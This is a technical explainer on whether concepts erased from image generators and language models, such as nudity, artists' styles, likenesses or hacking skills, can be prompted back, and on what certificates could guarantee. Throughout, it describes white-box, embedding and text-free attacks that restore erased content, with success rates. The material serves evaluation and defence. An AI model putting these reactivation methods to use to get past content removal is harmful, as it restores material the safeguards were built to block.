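# Certifying that content removed from an AI model cannot be prompted back

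## What it means to remove a concept, and why tests cannot prove it gone

Concept removal means editing a trained AI model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a living artist's style, a person's likeness, nudity or hazardous knowledge. Researchers call it concept erasure or unlearning. It is needed because image generators and language models learn from huge collections of web material that nobody can filter completely, and retraining a large model from scratch is expensive. Editing costs much less. Chen, Chen and colleagues timed a range of methods on a single graphics processor in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). Among the methods that change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the fastest took about a minute and the slowest about ten hours.

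The result is an edited model, and whoever is responsible for it has to know whether the concept can come back, which is called reactivation. Developers usually test for this by attacking the edited model with many prompts and counting how many succeed. Although this is a good way to find faults, it can't easily establish that there are none, partly because of how these models work.

### From prompt to output

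Most research on removal uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes its parts. The model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder turns the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers for each token, which the rest of the model uses in place of the words. A denoiser then starts from random noise and subtracts a little of it at each step, typically over 40 or 50 steps, until a picture remains. The denoiser works on a compressed form of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

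The embedding steers the denoiser through what the field calls guidance. At each step the denoiser predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt's embedding *c* and once with the embedding of an empty prompt, ∅, and the model combines the two:

Φ(z, ∅) + α · [Φ(z, c) − Φ(z, ∅)]

Here *z* is the unfinished picture, Φ is the denoiser's prediction, and α is a number above 1 that amplifies the difference the prompt makes. The prompt affects the picture only through the bracket, not the first term, so an edit can break the link between the words "Van Gogh" and a Van Gogh sky while the denoiser can still produce one.

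The starting noise is random, so one prompt gives different pictures on different runs and may bring the concept back in only some of them. The leakage probability is the chance that one output contains the removed content, either for a given prompt or for prompts drawn from a given distribution. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the version for a distribution of prompts and calls it concept risk. It also defines a function *h* that gives, for each embedding, the chance that a picture made from it shows the concept.

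Language models also begin with tokens and embeddings. The network uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. For a language model, the leakage probability is the chance that the finished answer contains the removed material. The measurements below all come from image generators.

### What an edit changes

Kim and Qi sort the methods into three families. Fine-tuning trains the model further until it responds to the unwanted concept, such as "Van Gogh", as the original model responded to a harmless one, such as "artist". Closed-form editing aims for the same substitution but calculates the new weights in a single step, mostly in the layers where the embedding enters the denoiser. Intervention during generation changes the embedding or the guidance in each run and leaves the weights unchanged.

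In its general form, fine-tuning looks for weights that make this quantity small:

‖Φ_new(z, c_erase) − Φ_old(z, c_target)‖²

The formula compares predictions at c_erase, the embedding of the prompt the developer chose to represent the concept. It does not constrain the model at any other embedding. In practice an edit also affects neighbouring prompts, but people find out how far it spreads only after making it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, removed "nudity" from a model and compared the denoiser's predictions before and after. The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" had changed a lot, but those for "sexual" and "erotic" had changed little.

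The families also differ in how easily someone can undo them. Chen and colleagues point out that users can switch off an intervention by changing a few lines of code, which rules it out for models that the public can download. Users can't switch off edits to the weights this way, but Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that the edits can fade when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Researchers have since extended removal to newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and to video generators, according to *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026).

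### Counting successful attacks

Nobody can inspect every picture by eye, so tests rely on a detector, a classifier that decides whether an output contains the removed content. Let D equal 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The tester assembles a finite set A of adversarial prompts, runs each prompt *p* through the edited model *f*, and takes the average:

attack success rate = (1/|A|) · Σ D(f(p)), summed over the prompts p in A

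If 40 of 200 prompts bring the concept back, the attack success rate is 20%.

The figure can be no more accurate than the detector. Chen and colleagues had people label 8,015 generated pictures, then ran several detectors on them. One detector, a model that answers questions about images, caught 95% of the pictures labelled as horror. Another, built specifically to recognise unsafe images, caught 16%. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem, false alarms. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, flagged 36 of 118 cases (30.5%) from the paper's edited model, and the hits reproduced in the paper include male torsos, blurred patches and puppets. The team's own stricter rule flagged none of the 118, but it missed 4 of the 19 examples that did show nudity in a labelled set of 83, the same set the team had used to choose the rule's thresholds.

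The figure depends just as much on the attacker's access. White-box attacks need access to the edited model's weights, while black-box attacks do not. Some attacks need to set the embedding directly, which gives them a larger space to search than written text does, as *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) notes. Others need control of the denoiser and use no text. In *AEGIS*, Li and colleagues tested a model edited to remove nudity with ESD, a much-studied fine-tuning method. Unaltered prompts brought nudity back 20% of the time, and a white-box attack did so 76% of the time. For AdvUnlearn, a method that trains the model against adversarial prompts, the rates were 15% and 65%.

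Xiang and colleagues ran the same white-box attack on an AdvUnlearn model they chose themselves. They report a success rate of 23% with NudeNet and 0.7% with the stricter rule. This gives three published rates for one removal method under one attack, 65%, 23% and 0.7%. The last two differ only because of the detector. The gap between the teams may come from different versions of the edited model or from details of the set-up. An attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the detector, model version and set-up.

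### Unlikely, or only out of reach

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that edits work in two different ways, which may explain why a model that withstands one attack gives way to another. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the concept itself unlikely. Guidance still points towards it, but the denoiser ends up at a neighbouring concept that has remained probable. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disrupts the guidance, so the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the model can still draw it. Ordinary prompts cannot distinguish the two cases, since both produce a plausible picture without the concept.

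To separate them, Lu and colleagues applied seven concept-removal methods to Stable Diffusion, targeting ten objects and three art styles, and tested the edited models with different kinds of access. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the removed concept. The last column gives the same percentage for unrelated concepts, which the edit was supposed to leave alone.

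| Method | Ordinary prompts | White-box attack on the prompt | Access to the embedding | Access to the denoiser's unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
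| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |

All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts. But UCE, a closed-form method, rises from 4% to 71% once the attacker can set the embedding, as one would expect if the edit had only blocked access to the concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, stays below 7% throughout, but this comes with the worst score on unrelated concepts.

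STEREO fits neither description well. It holds up against the first three kinds of test, but the removed content reappears in 21% of cases under the fourth. Xiang and colleagues found a larger gap. On their STEREO model with Van Gogh's style removed, five attacks on the prompt succeeded 0% of the time, an attack on the embedding 4%, and an attack that used no text 46%. With Taylor Swift's likeness removed, the first six attacks all succeeded 0% of the time and the text-free one 94%.

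Lu and colleagues grant that their dichotomy is not absolute. Tests also cannot distinguish a destroyed concept from one that no attack has yet reached. VisualErase, the method Xiang and colleagues propose, scores no higher than 8% under any of the seven attacks for any of three concepts, and may have removed them. But STEREO blocked every attack on celebrities until someone tried one without text.

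### More queries, more successes

Even when the model, the detector and the type of attack are fixed, the rate depends on how many queries the attacker makes. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) measured this dependence in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They removed sexual content from SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, using one method from each family. These were ESD, UCE and TraSCE, which intervenes during generation. They then attacked the three edited models with three published attacks, using budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

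At 100 queries the attack success rate was 0% for every model. At 10,000 it was 8% for ESD, 60% for TraSCE and 65% for UCE. The highest single runs reached about 20% for ESD and 80% for the other two. None of the three curves had levelled off.

The attack success rate depends on both the model and the attacker's effort. With more queries, the average rate rose and the spread between seeds widened. If the rate were an estimate of a fixed property of the model, the spread would have narrowed around a steady value. The 0% rate at 100 queries therefore set no upper limit on the rate an attacker who makes more queries could reach. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports the worst result over several attacks, which is a tougher test but still covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

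Some rise with budget is almost unavoidable, since a longer search can keep whatever a shorter one found, so the 65% should not be read as a leakage probability. If each query had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in N queries would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N, or 1% for 100 queries, about 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. Real attacks do not draw prompts independently, but this illustration shows that a model that hardly ever leaks on a single random try can still produce a steep curve. The experiment covers only one method from each of the three families, one concept and one small model, so it does not show that the curves would go on to 100% or that fine-tuning is safer than the other two families.

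### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proved upper bound on reactivation over a stated set or distribution of prompts, under stated assumptions. Some certificates hold only with a stated confidence, such as 99%, because their proof includes a statistical step.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any embedding within a distance of 0.1 from the embedding of "a painting by Van Gogh" can still make the edited model produce a Van Gogh. She generates one picture from each of 1,000 of these embeddings, and the detector flags none, so her attack success rate is 0%. But the model might still produce a perfect Van Gogh from any embedding in some narrow region that her sample missed, and an attacker who found that region would succeed every time.

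Now suppose that she can prove two things about *h*, the function that gives the leakage probability at each embedding. At the centre it is at most 1%, and it never changes by more than 0.2 per unit of distance. Then at every embedding *x* within the distance of 0.1,

h(x) ≤ 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.03

That is a certificate. It covers infinitely many embeddings, nearly all of them untried, and it holds however long an attacker searches among them. But it applies only to what one detector classifies as a Van Gogh, and it depends on the limit of 0.2, which someone has to prove for a real network with a great many weights. It also weakens with distance. Five units from the centre, the same formula gives an upper bound of 1.01 on the probability of leakage, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1.

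The auditor's 1,000 pictures can support a bound on the average leakage over a distribution of embeddings, provided that she fixed the distribution in advance and drew the embeddings from it at random. Mansi and colleagues build their certificate on this kind of sampling. The pictures cannot support a bound that holds for every embedding. Prompts found by an attack support neither bound, because they are not a random sample.

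Attacks remain useful for checking a certificate. If an attacker finds an embedding within the certified distance of 0.1 at which the concept returns in, say, half of a few hundred pictures, then the proof contains an error or one of its assumptions is false. A failed attack, however, does not prove that the certificate is correct.

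## Stating what is to be guaranteed

A proof needs an exact statement, and "the concept stays removed" can mean at least four things. A model may satisfy one of them while badly failing another. A further guarantee, certified data deletion, is also called unlearning, but it concerns the training data and does not by itself limit what the model produces.

### Four claims about the edited model

Write *f*(p, ξ) for the output of the edited model on the prompt *p*. The symbol ξ stands for everything random in the run, such as the starting noise of an image generator or the draws by which a language model picks its tokens. Let C equal 1 if an output contains the removed content and 0 if it does not. The leakage probability of a prompt is then

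h(p) = Pr[C(f(p, ξ)) = 1]

This is the function *h* from the auditor's example, where *p* is either a written prompt or an embedding. Let S be a set of prompts and P a distribution over S.

| Claim | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Absolute | No prompt in the set can cause reactivation | C(f(p, ξ)) = 0 for every p in S and every ξ |
| (b) Per-prompt | Every prompt in the set has a leakage probability of at most ε | h(p) ≤ ε for every p in S |
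| (c) Average | The leakage probability, averaged over the distribution, is at most ε | E[h(p)] ≤ ε for p drawn from P |
| (d) Sampled | The average claim, with confidence 1 − δ | Pr[E[h(p)] ≤ B] ≥ 1 − δ, where the auditor calculates B from random samples |

An absolute guarantee that the removed content will never appear is usually unattainable. A language model calculates token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so if it samples from all tokens, every possible text has some chance of appearing, including the forbidden one. Only an added rule that blocks certain tokens or discards certain answers could reduce that chance to zero. An image generator starts from noise that can take any value, so a proof would have to cover every possible value.

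The per-prompt claim is the natural choice when there is an attacker, but it only limits the chance of a leak in a single output to ε. An attacker can run the same prompt many times, so keeping the chance of any leak below 1% over 1,000 runs requires an ε of about 0.00001.

The average claim is much weaker than the per-prompt claim. Suppose that S contains 10,000 prompts, all equally likely. In one edited model, a single prompt brings the concept back every time and the other 9,999 never do. In another, every prompt brings it back once in 10,000 runs. The average leakage probability is 0.0001 in both, and a million requests drawn from P would produce about 100 leaks from either. But an attacker who learned the one bad prompt could make the first model leak on every run. For that model, the average claim holds with ε = 0.0001, while the per-prompt claim fails for any ε below 1.

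An average limits how common bad prompts can be. If the average leak probability is at most ε, then prompts that leak with probability *t* or more make up at most ε/t of the distribution. With ε = 0.0001 and t = 0.5, that is 2 prompts in 10,000. But to exclude a single prompt that always leaks, the average would have to be smaller than the probability of drawing that prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts, so for written text no measurable average would be small enough.

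The sampled claim adds a second kind of uncertainty. If an auditor draws 300 prompts at random, runs each once and sees no leak, she can state with 95% confidence that the average leakage probability is at most 1%. That bound is true for the model with one bad prompt, even though her sample had a 97% chance of missing that prompt. The δ in the formula is the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false bound, not the rate at which the model leaks.

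A guarantee about the average over prompts is easily mistaken for one about every prompt. Mansi and colleagues first define a bound that holds with certainty, but they call it intractable because it would require checking a continuous set of embeddings, all the sampler's noise and a perfect judge of the pictures. They settle for a claim based on sampling. Their introduction nevertheless describes the bound as holding "uniformly over the concept neighbourhood", which sounds like a claim about every prompt. The quantity they define is an average over a distribution on that neighbourhood, so the bound could be low even if every embedding in a narrow region leaks.

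### What counts as the content

All four claims contain C, which somebody has to define. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives examples of how open that definition can be. A request to make a language model forget Stephen King could refer to the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Removing help with bomb-making could mean blocking only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of general chemistry as well. These are policy decisions that the training data cannot settle, so two certificates for "the same" concept may cover different things.

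Even with a written policy, the detector D has to stand in for C in practice. To see what this costs, split the leaks into those the detector flags and those it misses:

Pr[C = 1] ≤ Pr[D = 1] + Pr[C = 1 and D = 0]

A proof about the detector bounds only the first term on the right. If the detector catches a share *s* of the pictures that show the concept, the true leakage probability can be as high as the detected one divided by *s*. Chen and colleagues measured catch rates of 95% and 16% for horror pictures. If those rates carried over to the edited model, a certified 1% would allow a true rate of up to about 1.05% with the better detector and 6.25% with the worse. They may not carry over, since an edited model can produce distorted versions of a concept that were not in the detector's training data.

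For a claim about an average, an auditor can measure the share the classifier misses by having people label a random sample of the edited model's outputs. Mansi and colleagues include a similar correction. In their worked example, about violence in an unedited model, the picture classifier was wrong on 13.7% of the validation images, and they add that figure to the bound.

The per-prompt claim is harder to correct for the detector's misses, because the catch rate would have to hold at every prompt in the set, and an attacker can search for pictures that people recognise but the detector does not. A per-prompt certificate should therefore name its detector. Usually the proof shows only that "this version of NudeNet flags at most 1% of outputs", not that "at most 1% of outputs show nudity".

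### Certified data deletion

Certified data deletion starts from a list of training examples, called the forget set, such as the records of a person who has asked for erasure under European privacy law. It aims to produce a model no different from one trained without those examples.

The surest way to get such a model is exact retraining, which means discarding the forget set and training again from scratch. This is rarely practical for large models. Yoon and colleagues point out that, besides the computation required, the original training pipeline or a record of where the data came from may no longer exist.

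The alternative is to edit the trained model and prove that the result is close to a retrained one. Training involves chance, so the proof compares two distributions of models. For every set W of possible weights, it has to show that

Pr[edited model in W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in W] + δ

Pr[retrained model in W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[edited model in W] + δ

The letters ε and δ also appear in the four claims, but here they measure the difference between two models. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, any outcome that has a 1% probability for the retrained model has a probability of at most about 2.7% for the edited one. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls exact unlearning.

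Guo, Goldstein, Hannun and van der Maaten used this comparison in 2020. In 2021, Sekhari and colleagues also put the retrained model through the deletion procedure, with an empty forget set, so that both models are treated the same way. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) covers both versions with a looser definition, which requires only that some procedure without access to the forget set could have produced a similar result.

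A procedure can satisfy such a definition and still produce a useless model. Setting every weight to zero satisfies it perfectly, because a procedure that never saw the forget set could do the same. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) warns against relying on certified unlearning for privacy without also analysing whether the resulting model is correct.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Most earlier proofs of deletion required the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) to have a single valley or be smooth to a known degree. These conditions exclude most neural networks. Koloskova and colleagues avoid both by adding noise. The main version of their method has three stages.

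1. Treat the model's weights as one long vector, and if its length exceeds a limit C₀, scale it down to C₀.
2. Take T training steps on the retained data only. At each step, cut the gradient (the direction in which the error changes fastest) to a length of at most C₁, move against it with step size γ, and add random noise of variance σ² to every weight.
3. Continue with ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data until the model is accurate again.

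To see why this works, imagine one run that starts from the original model and another that starts from a model trained without the forget set. After the first stage their weights are at most 2C₀ apart. The limit on the gradient controls how much further apart each step can push them, and the noise blurs the difference that remains until the result no longer reveals which run produced it. The third stage uses none of the forgotten data, so it cannot weaken the guarantee. The variance that the proof requires is

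σ² = 9 · log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

Adding steps at first reduces the noise needed at each step, but too many steps let the two runs drift apart. The best number of steps is T = C₀/(C₁γ). For example, with C₀ = C₁ = 1, γ = 0.001, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it is 1,000, and each step adds noise of standard deviation 0.64 to each weight. Adding all the noise at once would require a standard deviation of 9.7. The noise added over many steps also accumulates, but the training between steps can repair some of the damage.

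The proof holds for any loss function and any method of training the original model. It requires the retained data, plain stochastic gradient descent during the noisy stage, and the limits on length. The only property of the starting weights it uses is their length, so noise that hides whether the model saw the forget set also hides most of what else the model had learned. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps. It then overtook retraining from scratch within about one pass through the data, so the model had kept some useful information, which an ε of 1 allows.

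The savings were moderate. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 20,000 weights and a random tenth of the data as the forget set, noisy fine-tuning took 10 passes to reach 40% accuracy, compared with 18 for retraining, and 23 passes to reach 50%, compared with 30. In a larger test, Koloskova and colleagues took a network already trained on public data and deleted examples only from a small new part at its end. On CIFAR-100, noisy fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

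Scale is the main obstacle, as the paper acknowledges. Each weight needs its own noise, so at the same settings the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the noise vector would be about 224 times as long as for the CIFAR-10 network, while the limit on the length of the weight vector would stay the same.

Work in 2026 refined these methods without removing that obstacle. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) shows that deletion can need less noise than differential privacy, a related guarantee that must protect every training record, not only the forgotten ones. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) identifies a problem that matters more for concept removal. It studies methods that use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where retraining would have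 ended, prove that the estimate is within some distance Δ, and add noise in proportion to Δ. These methods assume that the forget set is a random sample of the training data. When the deletions concentrate on one topic, the estimate gets worse, the provable Δ grows and the extra noise damages the model. A forget set of every Van Gogh in a training collection is about as concentrated as one can be. Guo and Cao address the problem by taking several shorter steps, each confined to a region where the estimate is reliable. They illustrate the problem on a small CIFAR-10 classifier.

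The proof for noisy fine-tuning does not require a random forget set, though the CIFAR-10 tests used one. Mansi and colleagues report that nobody had applied a deletion certificate to a text-to-image model's generation process.

### Why deletion does not prevent reactivation

Suppose that someone did obtain a deletion certificate for a large image generator. Let *r* be the probability that the retrained model leaks on a given prompt. Producing a picture uses only the weights and fresh randomness, so the two inequalities carry over from weights to pictures:

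(r − δ) / e^ε ≤ leakage probability of the edited model ≤ e^ε · r + δ

All these probabilities average over the randomness of training and editing. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 as before, if the retrained model leaks 0.1% of the time, the edited model leaks at most about 0.27% of the time, which is a useful bound. If the retrained model leaks 40% of the time, the upper bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out, while the lower bound guarantees that the concept comes back at least about 15% of the time.

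What the certificate guarantees depends on *r*, which it does not specify. *r* could be high for at least two reasons. Yoon and colleagues note that the same information often appears elsewhere in the training data, as duplicates, paraphrases or independent accounts, and that a correctly edited model should then still produce it. A model can also assemble a concept from parts. For example, a model that has never seen a Van Gogh may still be able to produce thick brushstrokes, swirling skies and cypress trees, and a prompt can ask for them together.

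Preventing leaks does not guarantee deletion either. A language model that refuses every question about a topic may never leak, yet differ greatly from a retrained model, which would answer some of those questions from other sources. Deletion is the right guarantee for a person who wants their records out of a model, but it can be irrelevant to someone who wants an output never to appear.

When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it provided an unusually clear measurement of how much hacking ability can remain after related training data is removed. The model has nearly 3 trillion weights, which the company planned to make public by 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and practice tasks but kept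 general coding. It also trained a comparison version without those cuts. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the comparison version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the version with the cuts solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3, the model on which both build, had solved 33.3%.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a demanding test in which the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The targets included the Linux kernel.

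According to Maier, Moonshot kept the base of Kimi K3 and removed the data only from the later stages of training, so the 81% may partly reflect what the base had already learned. Some hacking material may also have got past the filter. But a model that can read and write complex code has most of what it needs to find flaws in it, and Moonshot deliberately kept that ability. Moonshot's stated aim was also narrower than removal. It did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

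If Moonshot had instead edited the 90.5% version and proved the result indistinguishable from the 81% one, with ε and δ both zero, the deletion certificate would have been perfect, but the edited model would still have solved 81% of the tasks.

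## Choosing which prompts to cover: embeddings or written text

A per-prompt guarantee covers every prompt in a set, and whoever issues it must choose that set. The choice depends on a threat model, which states what the adversary may change, by how much, and with what access to the model. Researchers mostly use threat models in which the adversary alters either the prompt's embedding or its written text.

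### Two kinds of adversary

In the embedding-space threat model, the adversary starts from the embedding x₀ of some prompt and may replace it with any embedding in a ball around it:

B(x₀, r) = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r}

The radius *r* is usually a straight-line distance. Some researchers instead limit the change to each number separately, which turns the ball into a cube. Interpreting a radius requires knowing the type of distance and the size of the embedding. For example, changing every number by 0.05 moves an embedding of 30 numbers by a straight-line distance of 0.27. The same change would move an embedding in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, by about 20, because it has 77 × 2,048 = 157,696 numbers.

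In the discrete threat model, the adversary starts from a written prompt p₀ and may make up to *k* changes:

N(p₀, k) = {p : d(p, p₀) ≤ k}

Here *d* is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The units can be characters, words or tokens.

Anyone who can type a prompt can make discrete changes to it. Setting the embedding directly normally requires the weights, because otherwise the text encoder computes it from what the user types. But someone with the weights can also move the embedding as far past radius *r* as they like, take control of the denoiser, or fine-tune the model until the concept returns. So a ball does not describe any real attacker very well. It is more useful for covering written prompts, because if it contains the embeddings of all the prompts people might type, a proof about the ball applies to those prompts too.

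Proofs are easier with embeddings because they lie in a continuous space. If there is a limit on how fast the leakage probability changes, a measurement at the centre of a ball can be extended to the whole ball, as in the auditor's example. Text has no points between one prompt and the next, so there is no slope to limit. But only finitely many prompts are within *k* changes of a given one, so a proof can count them, group them or, if there are few enough, check each one.

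Most research on changes to text concerns classifiers, where the adversary has to preserve the meaning because otherwise a different answer would not be a mistake. For this reason, *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) studies only character changes. It cites a token-level attack that altered the meaning in 56.5% of cases. Its tests on image generators also exclude changes that create a new English word. A certificate for concept removal should not adopt such rules, because a prompt that brings the concept back matters whether or not the change altered its meaning.

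### What lies inside a ball

Every prompt has an embedding, but most points in the embedding space do not correspond to a prompt. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap, a term they also use for an encoder's errors, such as placing sentences with different meanings close together. Because of the gap, a proof that covers infinitely many embeddings may still cover very few sentences.

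Casadio and colleagues measured the problem on two small classifiers with about 10,000 weights each. One recognises users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. Both take sentence embeddings of 30 numbers as input. The team drew regions around 3,400 robot questions and 989 medical ones, then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a region. To see how many sentences the regions covered, they generated new versions of the questions with typos and with dropped, repeated or reordered words. They also had a language model rewrite the medical questions. The table shows the share of regions where the proof succeeded and the share of new sentences that fell inside a region.

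| Region | Robot: proved | Robot: sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube around each question, ±0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Cube around each question, ±0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box fitted to edited versions of each question | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One large box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

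The verifier can almost always complete a proof for the smallest cubes, but nearly all of them are empty. Only 10 of 11,209 new medical sentences fell inside one. Cubes ten times as wide hold more than a quarter of the sentences, but the verifier can prove very little about them.

Boxes fitted to real edited sentences do better because they extend only in the directions the edits move the embedding. With a more precise verifier and a network trained against attacks inside such boxes, the provable share rose to 45% for the robot questions and 82% for the medical ones. A third verifier reached 88% on the medical set.

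These figures still overstate what the proofs cover, because they count sentences inside every region, including regions for which the proof failed. For the robot questions, 38.5% of the sentences fell inside the wider cubes, but the verifier could not prove any of those cubes. The new sentences also came mostly from the same kinds of edit that the team used to fit the boxes, so they are weak evidence about paraphrases that someone writes freely. More than half of them still fell outside nearly every type of region, which suggests that many paraphrases would too.

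A large enough ball has the opposite problem, since it includes text that nobody would consider related to the prompt. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show this for CLIP, a family of models that place images and captions in a shared space and supply the text encoders for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. For each of 100 captions, they used an optimiser to search for other text with nearly the same embedding. With the Stable Diffusion 1.5 encoder, the text they found contained only 34% of the caption's words on average, yet the cosine similarity between the two embeddings (which is 1 when they point the same way) averaged 0.89. At that similarity, two embeddings of length 1 are √(2 − 2 × 0.89), or about 0.47, apart.

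For concept removal this is partly good news. Automated attacks tend to produce garbled prompts, which no list of paraphrases would contain but a ball might. A narrower region can miss them. Mansi and colleagues define their neighbourhood as

{x_c + U_c·α : ‖α‖ ≤ r}

where x_c is the embedding of a prompt that names the concept and the columns of U_c are directions associated with it. In their experiments U_c is a single direction. The neighbourhood therefore consists of 600 line segments, one through each of 600 prompts, and the team generated about 20 pictures from each segment.

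In 4 of 36 combinations of removal method, model and type of concept, at least one published attack had a higher success rate than the certified bound. The largest gap was for art styles removed with MACE, where the bound was 42.7% and an attack succeeded 50.2% of the time. Mansi and colleagues attribute this to garbled prompts that their direction misses, which they call unrealistic. One example, aimed at Japanese ukiyo-e prints, mixes "kimono" and "ancestral" with fragments of words. However, anyone could paste such a prompt into a text box. The explanation may also be incomplete, because their bound limits an average, and a search can exceed that average even within the segments.

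### How far small edits move an embedding

Whether a ball covers a set of written prompts depends on how far editing a prompt moves its embedding. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested seven CLIP models on 190 video-search queries. They changed each query slightly, used both versions to rank about a million video frames, and compared the rankings. Instability averaged 0.568 on a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 1 (nothing in common), with more weight on the top results.

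Paraphrases and queries cut down to their keywords had the largest effects. But even adding a full stop changed the results. Tran and Rossetto also measured how far each edit moved the embedding and calculated a second figure, which they call brittleness:

brittleness = log(instability × typical distance between different queries / distance moved)

Brittleness was highest for changes to punctuation and case, which barely move the embedding but change the ranking disproportionately. A certificate's ball can therefore easily contain such an edit and still be hard to prove anything about, because the output may change steeply inside it. Rankings probably exaggerate the problem, though, because many frames among a million are nearly tied, and a tiny shift can reorder them without changing what an image generator would draw.

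Robust training can make an encoder less sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained CLIP text encoders on 80,000 captions. For each caption, their attack tries 50 random positions and picks the one where a change moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. The encoder learns to give the altered caption an embedding close to the one the original encoder gave the unaltered caption. The rest of the image generator doesn't need to change, because the embeddings of ordinary prompts hardly change.

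The table shows the results for the encoder used in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first two rows give accuracy at sorting news stories by topic. The last two show how often a search ranked the right picture first, for the ordinary model and for one whose image encoder was also trained for robustness.

| Test | Ordinary encoder | Robust encoder |
|---|---|---|
| News topics, no attack | 74.4% | 73.9% |
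| News topics, one character changed | 44.7% | 60.1% |
| Picture search, no attack | 49.1% | 48.7% |
| Picture search, two characters changed | 30.7% | 40.2% |

The robust encoders recover roughly half of the performance lost to the attacks and lose half a percentage point or less on ordinary text. Tran and Rossetto included one of these encoders among their seven models, and it was one of the two least brittle, although paraphrases still changed its rankings. The training reduces the largest movement that an attack happened to find, but it gives no proven limit on the largest movement possible, so it does not produce a certificate.

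Neither study gives a radius that could be used directly in a certificate for an image generator. Both compare single vectors that summarise the whole text, whereas the denoiser in Stable Diffusion uses a separate vector for each token. Inserting one word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token by one place, which can change the full list of vectors a great deal even if the summary vector hardly changes.

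### From an embedding guarantee to a written one

An embedding guarantee implies a discrete one on a single condition. Let E(p) be the embedding of the prompt *p*, and let R be the furthest that any allowed change can move it:

R = max ‖E(p) − E(p₀)‖, taken over all p in N(p₀, k)

If R is no larger than the certified radius *r*, every allowed prompt lies in the ball, so the bound applies to all of them. If R is larger, at least one allowed prompt lies outside the ball, and the certificate does not cover it.

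With the auditor's figures, if the worst allowed edit moved the embedding by 0.47, the bound would be 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.47, or about 10%. With a limit of 2 per unit instead of 0.2, the bound would be 95%, which guarantees very little.

One way to find R is to embed every allowed prompt. CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, so each position in a prompt allows 49,407 substitutions. For a prompt of 10 tokens, the number of prompts within *k* substitutions is

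Σ C(10, j) × 49,407^j, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose which *j* tokens to replace.

| Substitutions allowed | Prompts, including the original | Time to embed them all at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
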